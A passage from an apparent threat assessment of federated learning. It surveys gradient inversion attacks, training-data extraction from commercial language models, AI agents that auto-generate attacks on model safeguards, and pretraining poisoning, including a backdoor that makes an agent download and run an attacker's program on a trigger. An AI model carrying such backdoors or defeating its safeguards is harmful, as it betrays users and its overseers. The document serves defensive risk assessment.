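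A failed attack proves little if the attack was weak, so the researchers first built a stronger one. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales values inside the network by their mean and variance over the current batch. The client also keeps a running average of these statistics and may send it back with the update. By default, the new average is 90% the old one and 10% the current batch. The server knows the old average because it sent it out, so it can work out the mean of the client's batch:

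$$\mu_{\text{batch}} = 10\,\mu_{\text{new}} - 9\,\mu_{\text{old}}$$

If the server sent out a running mean of 2.0 and got back 2.3, and the update gave the new batch a weight of 0.1, the batch mean was (2.3 − 0.9 × 2.0) / 0.1 = 5.0. Earlier attacks used the 2.3 directly, although most of it came from the server's own number. On one ResNet, using the exact batch mean instead raised the similarity between the reconstruction and the original image from 0.030 to 0.054, on a scale where 1 means identical. Both scores are very low, and the researchers judged success partly by eye.

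They also devised a feasibility probe, a cheaper test of whether a full attack has any chance:

1. Start from random noise $x_0$ and move in small steps along a straight line to the client's real picture $x^*$, through the points $x(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)x_0 + \alpha x^*$.
2. At regular points, measure how much the next step towards the real picture improves the match between the gradients.
3. Try ten random steps of the same length from the same point.
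4. Record how often the best random step improves the match more than the step towards the picture.

The probe requires the real picture, so it is a tool for defenders. It takes about 4,000 passes through the network, while a single attack takes about 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation than a pass. If the step towards the picture were no better than a random one, the best of ten random steps would beat it in 10 out of 11 cases, or about 91%.

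The researchers applied it to three object detectors, networks that locate and label objects in a picture. The table shows how often a random step won when the network normalized with statistics from the current picture and when it used fixed averages.

| Detector | Statistics from the current picture | Fixed averages |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 97% | 0% |
| RetinaNet | 88% | 68% |
| DETR | 91% | 91% |

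The first column is close to what chance would give, and full attacks under those conditions recovered no objects. With fixed averages, the attack on YOLOv8-nano produced a faint but visible picture. Clients do not normally train this detector that way, but an operator could choose that setting without realizing that it matters. The attack also worked only at double the usual numerical precision, because the match between the gradients varied by about one part in ten billion, so a tester who used the usual precision would have declared the system safe.

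The results for image classifiers depend heavily on details of the network. The small images were 32 × 32 pixels and the large ones 224 × 224.

| Classifier | Pictures | Number per update | What the attack recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, normalizing before each filtering step | Small | 16 | Recognisable content |
| ResNet-18, normalizing after each filtering step | Small | 16 | No meaningful content |
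| Swin-T | Large | 1 | Coarse shapes and colours |
| Swin-T | Large | 2 | Almost pure noise |
| SwinV2-T, ConvNeXt-T | Large | 1 | Weak traces of colour |
| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T | Large | 1 | Almost pure noise |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T, adapted to small pictures | Small | 1 | Accurate pictures |

The two versions of ResNet-18 differ only in the order of their operations, yet only one leaked. SwinV2-T resisted the attack in its usual form but leaked completely once the researchers adapted it to small images. Batch size alone doesn't predict leakage either, since one network leaked with 16 images per update while another stopped leaking at two. An operator therefore can't give "gradient inversion against image classifiers" a single rating and has to test its own network in the form that clients will train.

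To test their explanation that the updates lack the necessary information, Valadi and colleagues started some attacks from the real picture with noise added. Attacks on Swin-T recovered the picture from any starting point, but those on ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T produced results only about as good as their starting point. This supports the explanation but does not prove it. On ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, the step towards the picture was nearly always the best one available, so a better search might still succeed on those models.

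The study also used only one picture per setting. The large picture had leaked from Swin-T, and other networks may have different weak spots. The probe didn't help with large pictures because its random steps were too weak to succeed against any network.

### Why text leaks more easily

Valadi and colleagues expect no major advance in gradient inversion unless someone finds a new way for gradients to leak information, though researchers had already found one for text.

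Text was hard to recover at first because gradual adjustment works badly on words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot make a word slightly more like another word. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) reports that the attacks of 2019 and 2021 recovered one text per update. Two attacks from 2022 recovered four and eight, and a third recovered 128 by using a language model to guess plausible sentences.

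*DAGER* (2024) turned the fixed vocabulary into an advantage. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each by a list of $d$ numbers called its embedding. If $Z$ contains the inputs to a layer with weights $W$, and $Q$ its outputs, the gradient for the weights is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = Z^{\top}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q}$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings of the client's tokens. Suppose the embedding dimension $d$ is 3 and the client used two tokens. All the columns then lie in a plane, and the attacker can discard every token in the vocabulary whose embedding lies outside that plane. With three tokens, the columns can span the whole three-dimensional space, and the check rules out no tokens. The attack therefore requires the number of tokens in the update to be smaller than $d$. A second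 check, at the next layer, recovers the order of the words.

This method recovered complete batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly, without knowing what the client's texts were like. Larger language models have a larger $d$, so they leak more text per update. Among image models, by contrast, modern high-performance networks resisted attacks best. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) also concluded that researchers had underestimated the threat to language models.

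### Noise and partial training

The 2024 check is sensitive to noise, because even a small amount pushes the right tokens out of the plane. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) replaced the yes-or-no check with a distance that the attacker can reduce gradually. They attacked Gemma 3, a four-billion-parameter language model, using 16-token passages. The table shows the overlap between the recovered and the real tokens, where 100 is perfect.

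| Noise added to the gradient | *DAGER*, one passage | Kalikman and colleagues, one passage | Kalikman and colleagues, eight passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7 | 98.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | 97.4 | 83.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 94.1 | 27.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 71.1 | 19.4 |

An operator who added light noise in 2024 and saw the best attack collapse would have had good evidence for a low rating, but that evidence would have been out of date by June 2026. The operator could also have added much more noise, because the model's accuracy hardly suffered until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the strongest level in the table. These results favour the third position's approach, which is to add enough noise to meet a guarantee rather than just enough to defeat the attacks known so far.

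Operators can also reduce the information in each update by training only part of the model. With very large models, they often freeze the original parameters and train a small set of added ones. When Meerza and colleagues attacked updates from the language model Llama 2, each computed from four short sentences, word overlap fell from 96.6 with full training to 55.7 and 41.1 with two methods of this kind. That is a substantial reduction, but half the words of a confidential sentence may still be enough for an attacker.

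Another test used clinical notes, which are longer. Against GPT-2, an older and smaller model, word overlap fell from 77.0 with 16 notes per update to 20.2 with 128. At 128, the overlap of word pairs was only 7.6, so the attack was probably recovering mostly isolated words. Using large batches would help a hospital protect its notes, although names and diagnoses can be harmful even as isolated words.

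### A client attacks the others

In all these attacks, the server reads one client's update. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, showed in November 2026 that an ordinary client can recover text from the average of the others. The client compares two successive versions of the shared model to obtain the average gradient $G$ of all $c$ clients, and then removes its own gradient $G_{\text{own}}$:

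$$R = \frac{c\,G - G_{\text{own}}}{c - 1}$$

If three equally weighted hospitals average 4 for some parameter and one of them, the attacker, has a value of 1, the other two average (3 × 4 − 1) / 2 = 5.5.

The attacker next works out which tokens the others used. In many language models, only those tokens have non-zero entries in one part of the gradient, a leak that McMahan and colleagues described in 2016. The attacker assembles the tokens into candidate sentences and checks whether each has left a consistent trace in the gradient. Subtracting the traces of confirmed sentences makes the rest easier to find, and the attacker repeats the procedure until no new sentences turn up.

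In one test, four other clients contributed 128 sentences from film reviews. The first pass recovered 51 sentences exactly, and seven more passes recovered another 49. At best, the attack recovered 80.2% of the sentences. It also worked on averages with up to $4d$ tokens, where the 2024 check is useless.

The applicability filter can no longer remove this attack on the grounds that a system uses secure aggregation. Secure aggregation does not stop the attack, because the attacker only needs two versions of the shared model, which every participating client receives. A federation of hospitals that relies on secure aggregation while training a language model should therefore put the attack back on its list of applicable attacks.

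The attack has limits that affect its rating:

- Noise reduced exact recovery to zero at every level tested. The same was true of the 2024 attack until someone found a way around it. Limiting the length of updates had no effect.
- Recovery approaches zero as more text enters the average. If 1,000 phones each contribute ten sentences of 16 tokens, the average covers 160,000 tokens, about 39 times the $d$ of the largest model tested. The attack is mainly a threat to small federations.
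- It works fully only on models with a particular internal layout, such as Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version recovers text from others, but with more errors.
- The paper's summary gives a precision of 100%, meaning that every sentence reported as recovered is correct. With longer e-mails, precision was 80% at up to 64 tokens and 66.7% at up to 96, so a third of the longest "recovered" sentences were wrong.

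Shrikanth and colleagues also report that older attacks recovered no sentence exactly in any of their tests. That comparison is doubtful, because Kalikman and colleagues and Meerza and colleagues each got near-perfect results from the 2024 attack on small batches. That attack may not suit the models that Shrikanth and colleagues chose. Researchers also have little reason to tune a competitor's attack, so an operator should be wary of a low rating based on such a comparison.

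### From passages to whole books

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes how training-data extraction has developed. Early attackers who could see only a model's outputs extracted hundreds of word-for-word training passages, including rare and sensitive ones. Later research found that larger models memorize more and that repeating a text in the training data increases its memorization. Researchers have since reconstructed certain books almost completely from some models with public parameters.

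Commercial services add safeguards against the extraction of training text, with mixed success. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested 14 books on four of these services. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced training text without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the most text, but the paper warns against concluding that it had memorized the most. Services change over time, so the results apply only to the period of the tests. The paper tested so few books partly because of cost, which suggests that large-scale extraction was not yet trivial.

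Customers can often fine-tune commercial models by training them further on their own examples. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning three providers' models on one author's work led them to reproduce passages by unrelated authors. The three models tended to reproduce more text from the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90. About 90% of the extracted passages longer than 150 words did not occur in two very large collections of web text, but 80 of the 81 books tested were in known collections of complete books. The paper presents this as strong circumstantial evidence that the models were trained on whole copies.

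These results make it less reassuring when a hospital asks its own generative model for patient records and gets none. The model may still contain them, and someone who can fine-tune it may be able to extract them. Every client in a federation has what it needs to fine-tune the model.

Books are unusually easy to extract, however, because repetition increases memorization and a popular novel may occur in the training data many times. A hospital discharge letter may occur only once, so the share of a novel that an attacker can recover is a poor estimate of the share of a hospital's letters that could be recovered. The early extractions are a closer comparison because they included rare content, but they yielded far less text.

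### AI agents that develop attacks

Human researchers took several years to make progress on text, and AI agents may shorten such periods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of algorithms for attacking language models' safeguards, the results of each, and a program that scored new algorithms within a fixed computing budget. Without human help, they produced algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. Against one model, the best had a success rate of 80%, compared with at most 50% for the existing algorithms. The agents rarely came up with new ideas, so most of the gain apparently came from reworking known ones.

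*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) used a similar approach to look for weaknesses in commercial AI agents. The weaknesses it found led to successful attacks in 47.0% of new cases, compared with 32.8% for those found by the strongest rival search method. Finding them took 594 queries on one agent and 634 on another, while the rival methods needed at least 826 and 917.

Neither project attacked a federation. Recent research on gradient inversion has made only modest use of AI. Shrikanth and colleagues report that coding agents helped them debug programs and run minor tests. But much of the work in gradient inversion consists of tasks that agents do well, such as trying out settings, checking numerical precision and adapting an attack to another model. Agents are therefore likely to make attacks feasible sooner where the obstacle is effort, but not where it is missing information.

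There is more evidence on ordinary hacking. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency found them faster, cheaper and more persistent, but wrote that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The activity was also easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of it.

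A week later the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, from the trade site KBY Technologies, it did so because two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The November finding therefore describes what attackers were using that autumn, and the best models could already do more.

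Ordinary hacking can give an attacker the access needed to attack a federation. A thief who breaks into the contractor's archive gets every stored update, and one who breaks into a hospital's computers can copy the records without gradient inversion. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents make it worthwhile to attack niche systems that used to take too much manual work, and a federation of three hospitals is a niche system. Cheaper break-ins also weaken the estimate that attackers could realistically control at most 0.01% of phones for model poisoning, which rested mainly on the cost of breaking into them.

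### How well earlier ratings would have held up

An assessor who relied on published laboratory attacks in early 2022 would probably have rated gradient inversion as a serious threat to images and a minor one to text. For current models that order is reversed, so the first rating would have been too high and the second too low. Assessors who rate attacks by what works in deployed systems can fairly reply that the early attacks on images never met that standard. But they would also have rated the threat to text as low in 2022, and a law firm that sent model updates computed from confidential letters at the time cannot recall those updates.

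The second position would have rated both threats as high, which would have been right for text but too cautious for most modern image networks. Its supporters would have done better by asking what obstacle the attacker faced. For text, the update clearly contained the information, as McMahan and colleagues had pointed out in 2016 for simple models, and the obstacle was searching through combinations of words. For images, the obstacle appears to be missing information, and it has mostly remained since 2019.

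A mathematical result from 2024 showed that an attacker learns nothing from checking tokens against the gradient once the number of tokens reaches $d$. This limit applies only to that check, and the attack of November 2026 works beyond it. An assessor could easily have mistaken the 2024 result for a permanent limit on gradient inversion.

Light noise protected against the 2024 attack for about 25 months, and the limit on the number of tokens lasted about 30. If an obstacle had a 5% chance of falling each year, the rate used earlier as an illustration, it would have an 88% chance of lasting 30 months, so 5% looks too low for attacks on text. These two examples are not a fair sample, since they stand out because the obstacles fell. We can't estimate a better figure from them, but they do justify using a higher yearly chance for text than for pictures.

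Forecasts of how much easier attacks will become have been more accurate than one might expect. In an earlier assessment, NCSC wrote that by 2027 AI tools would "almost certainly" help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities and so increase the volume of attacks, which is broadly what it observed in autumn 2026. NCSC only had to predict that existing methods would become easier to use, not which new ones someone would invent.

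Evidence of current attacks can arrive late. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of vulnerabilities being found. Three weeks later, the agency reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks and dated its start to September. The two statements may rest on different measures, but an operator who waits for reports of successful attacks should allow for a delay of some months.

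## What growth in users and complexity does to the risk

A rating can also go out of date because the system changes, even if attack methods stay the same. Operators have good reasons to let a federation grow. In *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (Lee, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to recognise circuit parts in microscope images of chips performed better with more clients. Whether growth also helps an attacker depends mostly on whether the number of attackers grows with the federation.

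### A fixed number or a fixed share

An attacker who controls 1,000 phones has 0.1% of the clients in a federation of one million, but only 0.01% in a federation of ten million. If the attacker has to break into each phone separately, their budget limits how many they can control, so their share shrinks as the federation grows. If they instead rely on a malicious app that one person in a thousand installs, their share stays at 0.1%, and the larger federation contains 10,000 compromised phones. The assessor therefore has to ask how an attacker would obtain clients.

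*Find a Scapegoat* (2025) used hospital records from Texas to test an attack that combines poisoning and membership inference. With one malicious client, the attack became less accurate as the federation grew from 8 to 30 clients. In a federation of ten, its accuracy rose with the share of malicious clients, reaching nearly 100% against plain averaging when three were malicious.

*XFED* (2026) tested poisoning on a larger scale, with 10,000 clients, of which the server drew 100 per round. Against one filtering rule, the paper's measure of damage rose from 22 with 5% malicious clients to 73 with 20%, which left the model almost unusable. But even the 5% share, or 500 clients, is 500 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for model poisoning on phones. The test confirms that damage depends on the share of malicious clients, but it is a poor guide to the likely damage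 to a keyboard app.

### Being in a round and moving the average

Larger federations often sample more clients in each round, which makes a round more likely to include an attacker. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is about 10% when the server samples 100 clients and about 63% when it samples 1,000.

A round with 1,000 clients is less dangerous than it looks beside a round with 100, because each client has a tenth of the weight. If the server limits the length of every update to $\tau$ and weights clients equally, one attacker can contribute at most $\tau/100$ to the average in the smaller round and $\tau/1000$ in the larger one. Over many rounds, attackers supply 0.1% of the updates in both cases.

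| Clients | Compromised | Drawn per round | Chance of at least one attacker | Weight of one attacker | Attackers' average share of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 63% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

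This reassurance depends on the length limit. Without it, an attacker in a round of 1,000 participants can multiply the malicious update by 1,000 and cancel the dilution. Taking part in one round may then be enough for the attack to succeed, so larger rounds make a server without the limit more vulnerable.

### Privacy in a larger crowd

Growth also makes it harder for clients to spy on one another. According to *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, gradient inversion by a client that sees only the combined model becomes much less effective as the number of participants and the batch size increase. The attack of November 2026, in which one client recovered others' sentences from the average, has the same weakness.

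Adding users does not protect their data from a server that receives each update separately, because the server doesn't have to work from the average. Even secure aggregation may not help if the server is malicious. *Robbing the Fed* (2021) showed that small changes to the model let a server extract users' data from large aggregations that researchers had considered safe. An assessor can therefore lower the rating for inversion by other clients as a federation grows, but not the rating for inversion by a server that might alter the model.

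### Poisoned documents in collected text

Developers train large language models on text collected from the web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of this text to poison a model, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger ones. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor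 that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. They made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which saw more than 20 times as much clean text. The same pattern appeared when a finished model was fine-tuned to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

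If an attack still needs only 250 poisoned documents as the training data grows, growth helps the attacker, because a larger collection offers more places to plant them. But the backdoor tested made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and the largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a separate test of a backdoor that switches the language from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

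The result also does not apply to general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share $s$ of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The loss of quality $\Delta$ roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,s^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and on how far its training has progressed. If the clean text grows tenfold while the corrupted text stays the same, and $C$ and $a$ do not change, the damage falls by a factor of about $10^{a}$. With an illustrative $a$ of 0.5, it falls to about a third. An assessor should therefore think in numbers of documents for backdoors and in shares for untargeted poisoning.

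### How much effort 250 documents take

Publishing 250 documents is easy, but developers filter what they collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many poisoned web comments would get through. They found comments on 3.4% of sampled pages. When they simulated replacing comments with poison, 71.9% of the poisoned comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an inclusion rate of about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents included. To allow for error, they give a range of 100,000 to a million pages.

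Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comments. An attacker who skips such pages would need only about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300 comments, if websites accept them and the developer collects those pages. But the simulated comments averaged under 40 words, far shorter than the documents in the 2025 study, so 250 of them might not be enough. Some developers also have a model rewrite collected text, which removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of false claims in the researchers' tests.

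Graf and colleagues then trained models on comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean one. After instruction tuning, in which a model learns to answer requests, the difference fell to 2.6 points. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

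In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models to operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor was meant to make a poisoned model download and run a program from the attacker's website when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on a company's computers. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts succeeded after all later training, with 0.1% of the original text poisoned.

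| Parameters | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The difference may arise because ordinary instruction examples never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor, whereas a general preference for Boeing affects ordinary answers.

The 0.1% corresponds to about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut this to 2,500 for the largest model with the rare trigger, success fell from 20.0% to 1.4% in a single training run. This backdoor therefore needed far more than 250 documents, which shows that the near-constant number can be much larger for a complicated behaviour. The study does not contradict the near-constant result itself, because all three models trained on the same amount of text. The researchers did not test the file-path trigger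 at such low levels.

### When clean data makes a backdoor stronger

Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a language model to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists for other users, it answered in German 72% of the time if the request mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

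According to the researchers, Michael and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model cannot learn from those lists alone which of them goes with German. The clean lists contain the task without Michael, which lets the model learn that the name is the trigger. This works only if the clean lists closely resemble the poisoned ones, and the attack still needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

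This matters when a federation admits new members. If an auditor checks a hospital's notes by training a test model on them alone, the model may behave normally, and the backdoor may appear only after other hospitals add similar clean notes. The auditor would have to test the notes in a mixture. However, Clarke and colleagues did not test federated training, so the strength of the effect there is uncertain.

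### Why the near-constant result does not carry over directly

In the main 2025 experiments, training covered the whole collection, so the model saw all 250 poisoned documents however much clean text surrounded them. A cross-device federation samples its clients instead. If it runs $R$ rounds and draws $n$ of its $N$ clients each time, and $m$ clients are malicious, the expected number of malicious updates is

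$$A = \frac{R\,n\,m}{N}$$

If training runs for 2,000 rounds with 1,000 phones per round, and 1,000 phones in the federation are compromised, a federation of one million phones receives about 2,000 malicious updates. A federation of ten million receives about 200, and one of 100 million about 20. A fixed number of attackers therefore gets fewer chances to influence the model as the federation grows, unless the operator also trains for longer.

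Updates and documents are also different units. One malicious update may have more effect than one poisoned document, because a phone can train on many poisoned texts before it reports, or send an update that no text would have produced. But the server can limit the norm of each update, and documents are not limited in this way. The published results don't provide a way to convert 250 documents into a number of phones.

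Federations of institutions are closer to the 2025 experiments. If every hospital takes part in every round, a dishonest hospital knows the model will train on its 250 poisoned notes, perhaps many times. New members reduce that hospital's weight in the average but not how many rounds it joins. An assessor of a federation that fine-tunes a language model should therefore not assume that more clean data from other members will remove a backdoor.

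### More software and more suppliers

As a system becomes more complex, it also gains new places to attack. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) follows a federation from client selection to model release. Clients can exaggerate their computing power or data to get selected, and an intermediary can replace models or updates in transit. If the operator pays clients for their contributions, they gain a motive to cheat and another record to falsify, because they can overstate what they contributed. Once the model is public, users can try to mislead it with specially designed inputs.

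Each additional component can also have ordinary software flaws. If, for illustration, each has an independent 2% chance per year of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.98^5 \approx 10\%$ with five components and $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$ with twenty. Federated learning software has had such flaws. In 2022, Nvidia fixed one in its FLARE framework that could let an attacker on the network run their own programs, because the software used an unsafe method to turn received data back into program objects.

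A flaw in the app that every client runs undermines the assumption that the number of compromised clients is fixed. Someone who buys access to phones one at a time may never get beyond 1,000, but such a flaw could expose every client at once. The share of compromised clients then stays the same, or even rises, as the federation grows.

### The same data in several federations

A hospital may train on the same patients in two federations, one to predict heart failure and another to predict length of stay. The updates it sends to both may together reveal enough to reconstruct a patient's record, even if neither update does so alone.

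The tiny model from earlier predicts risk from age $x$ as $wx + b$. For the two patients aged 60 and 30, with error terms of 0.2 and 0.1, the gradients add up to 0.3 for $b$ and 15 for $w$. Many other pairs of patients would produce the same sums. If a second federation predicts the same risk for the same two patients, but its $w$ is larger by 0.01, each error rises by 0.01 times the patient's age, to 0.8 and 0.4. The second server then receives 1.2 for $b$ and 0.8 × 60 + 0.4 × 30 = 60 for $w$.

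If the two servers share what they have received, they can subtract:

- 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is 0.01 times the sum of the ages, so the ages add up to 90.
- 60 − 15 = 45, which is 0.01 times the sum of their squares, so the squares add up to 4,500.

The only two ages that fit are 60 and 30. A single server could also work out the ages from two rounds of updates if the hospital trained on the same two patients each time.

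In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Detecting Vulnerabilities of Heterogeneous Federated Learning Systems*, Huang (2026) tested this idea on image networks. The colluding servers search for a picture that matches the gradients from both tasks. In one test, the first task was to sort pictures into ten classes and the second was to separate animals from vehicles. The reconstructed picture scored 0.93 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.61 using only one task's gradient.

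Complex networks and detailed images usually make gradient inversion harder, as Lee and colleagues also found, but the second server helped the attack most in those cases. It also made larger batches vulnerable. On handwritten digits, an older single-server attack began to fail at eight images per update, while the colluding servers recovered recognisable images from batches of 64. The attack improved as Huang added servers, but hardly at all between four and five.

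The attack requires both updates to come from the same images. A hospital that trains for hundreds of steps on randomly chosen batches would rarely send such a pair, so the risk there is much smaller. The risk is greatest when clients have little data and send the gradient of a single step on all of it. Differential privacy limits the combined leak, but the privacy budgets add up across federations, and neither operator can calculate the total without knowing about the other.

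### Training on strangers' machines

Some projects now train language models on computers that volunteers or paid contributors connect over the internet. In May 2025, the company Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors' machines generated answers to practice problems, and the model learned from those answers. The company used a method called TOPLOC to check that the answers came from the right model.

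That check works because a contributor's answers can be compared with what the model should have produced. A server cannot make that comparison for an update computed from private data, so an open network that averages such updates has to rely more on length limits and filters.

Openness also changes the cost of an attack. An attacker can control 10% of a network of 100 machines by renting ten and registering them under different names, without breaking into anything. At that share, many laboratory attacks that seem unrealistic for phones become plausible.

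The attacker does not even need training data. Huang's dissertation also describes malicious clients that train on artificial images designed to confuse the shared model. In one test on pictures of clothing, these clients reduced the model's best accuracy from 82% to 22%, even though the server used trimmed mean. A reputation system may not stop malicious clients either. Li and colleagues describe an attack in which a client behaves well until it has a good reputation, poisons the model for a while, and then behaves well again to recover that reputation.

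In an open network, the assessor should estimate how much an attacker could spend and what share of the machines that would pay for. Growth reduces the risk only if it makes that share more expensive. Ten thousand honest machines protect well against an attacker who can afford ten, but not if the network pays contributors so well that an attacker can run thousands at a profit.

### Sizes and thresholds to write down

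An assessment should state the system's expected size at launch and near the end of its life, when it may be smaller. A keyboard app might start with one million phones, grow to ten million and shrink to 150,000 before the operator retires it. If an attacker controls 1,000 phones throughout, the malicious share is 0.1% at launch, 0.01% at the peak and 0.67% at the end. The remaining phones may also be too old to receive security updates.

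The assessor can then base a threshold on the evidence behind the rating. When update length was limited, untargeted poisoning did little damage in most of Shejwalkar and colleagues' tests with up to 1% malicious clients, and the single-client backdoor described earlier needed more than 1%. If 1,000 phones are compromised, they make up 1% of a federation of 100,000. A threshold of 200,000 would give the operator time to reassess before the federation becomes too small for the tests to support a low rating.

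| What to watch | When to reassess | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of phones | It falls below 200,000 | 1,000 attackers would exceed 0.5% of clients |
| Clients per round | It changes tenfold, or the operator removes the length limit | An attacker's chance of selection and influence change |
| Member institutions | One joins, or only three remain | A new member may be dishonest; if one more leaves, each of the last two can work out the other's update |
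| Text from outside | First use, then whenever one unverified source supplies 250 documents | A simple backdoor may need no more than that |
| Use of the same records elsewhere | A client joins a second federation | Two servers could combine their updates |
| Software and suppliers | A new component, or a flaw that lets outsiders run programs on clients | One flaw could compromise many clients at once |

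These numbers are examples for one app and one group of hospitals, and they need a safety margin because the tests behind them covered few systems. For instance, fewer than 250 documents could be enough for a backdoor that nobody has tested.

The server can automatically monitor the number of phones and the size of each round. It cannot detect whether a hospital uses the same patients' records in another federation, so the members' contract should require each hospital to report any such reuse before it joins another federation.

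## What attackers stand to gain

A growing system also becomes more rewarding to attack, because corrupting the model or stealing the data affects more people. One argument for rating attacks by what works today is that nobody would bother with gradient inversion when a stolen password gets the same result. The opposing argument is that nobody knows what attackers want, especially attackers who may appear in 20 years. What attackers have done so far partly supports each argument.

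### Chance, value and cost

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $p$, brings the attacker a value $V$ if it does, and costs $C$ either way. The expected profit is

$$G = pV - C$$

The attacker's cost includes working time, equipment and the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by what the attacker would then lose.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, assume that attackers act only if the attack is profitable. They expect defenders to pay for a defence only if it costs less than the damage it is likely to prevent. The attack also has to be a better option than every other route to the same end, such as ordinary intrusion or bribery. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, write that a real attacker takes the cheapest strategy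 that reaches the objective.

Researchers seldom estimate how much money and work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking and defending machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's work. Papers on attacks usually count queries to the model instead, which can be a misleading measure of effort. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first.

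### When a backdoor starts to pay

The figures in this example are illustrative, not market prices. A criminal wants a federated keyboard model to suggest a link to a fraudulent shop whenever someone types a certain phrase. Developing the backdoor takes $60,000 of specialist work. The criminal must also control 1% of the phones, at $1 each, which comes to one cent per user of the app. The backdoor has a 50% chance of working and would then bring in ten cents per user. With $N$ users, the expected profit in dollars is

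$$G = 0.5 \times 0.10N - 0.01N - 60{,}000 = 0.04N - 60{,}000$$

With one million users, the attack is feasible but not worth mounting, because the criminal would expect to lose $20,000. It breaks even only at 1.5 million users.

The criminal could also advertise the shop by text message. Suppose this costs $10,000 to set up and one cent per user to send, and brings in four cents per user. The profit from messaging $N$ users is then $0.03N - 10{,}000$ dollars.

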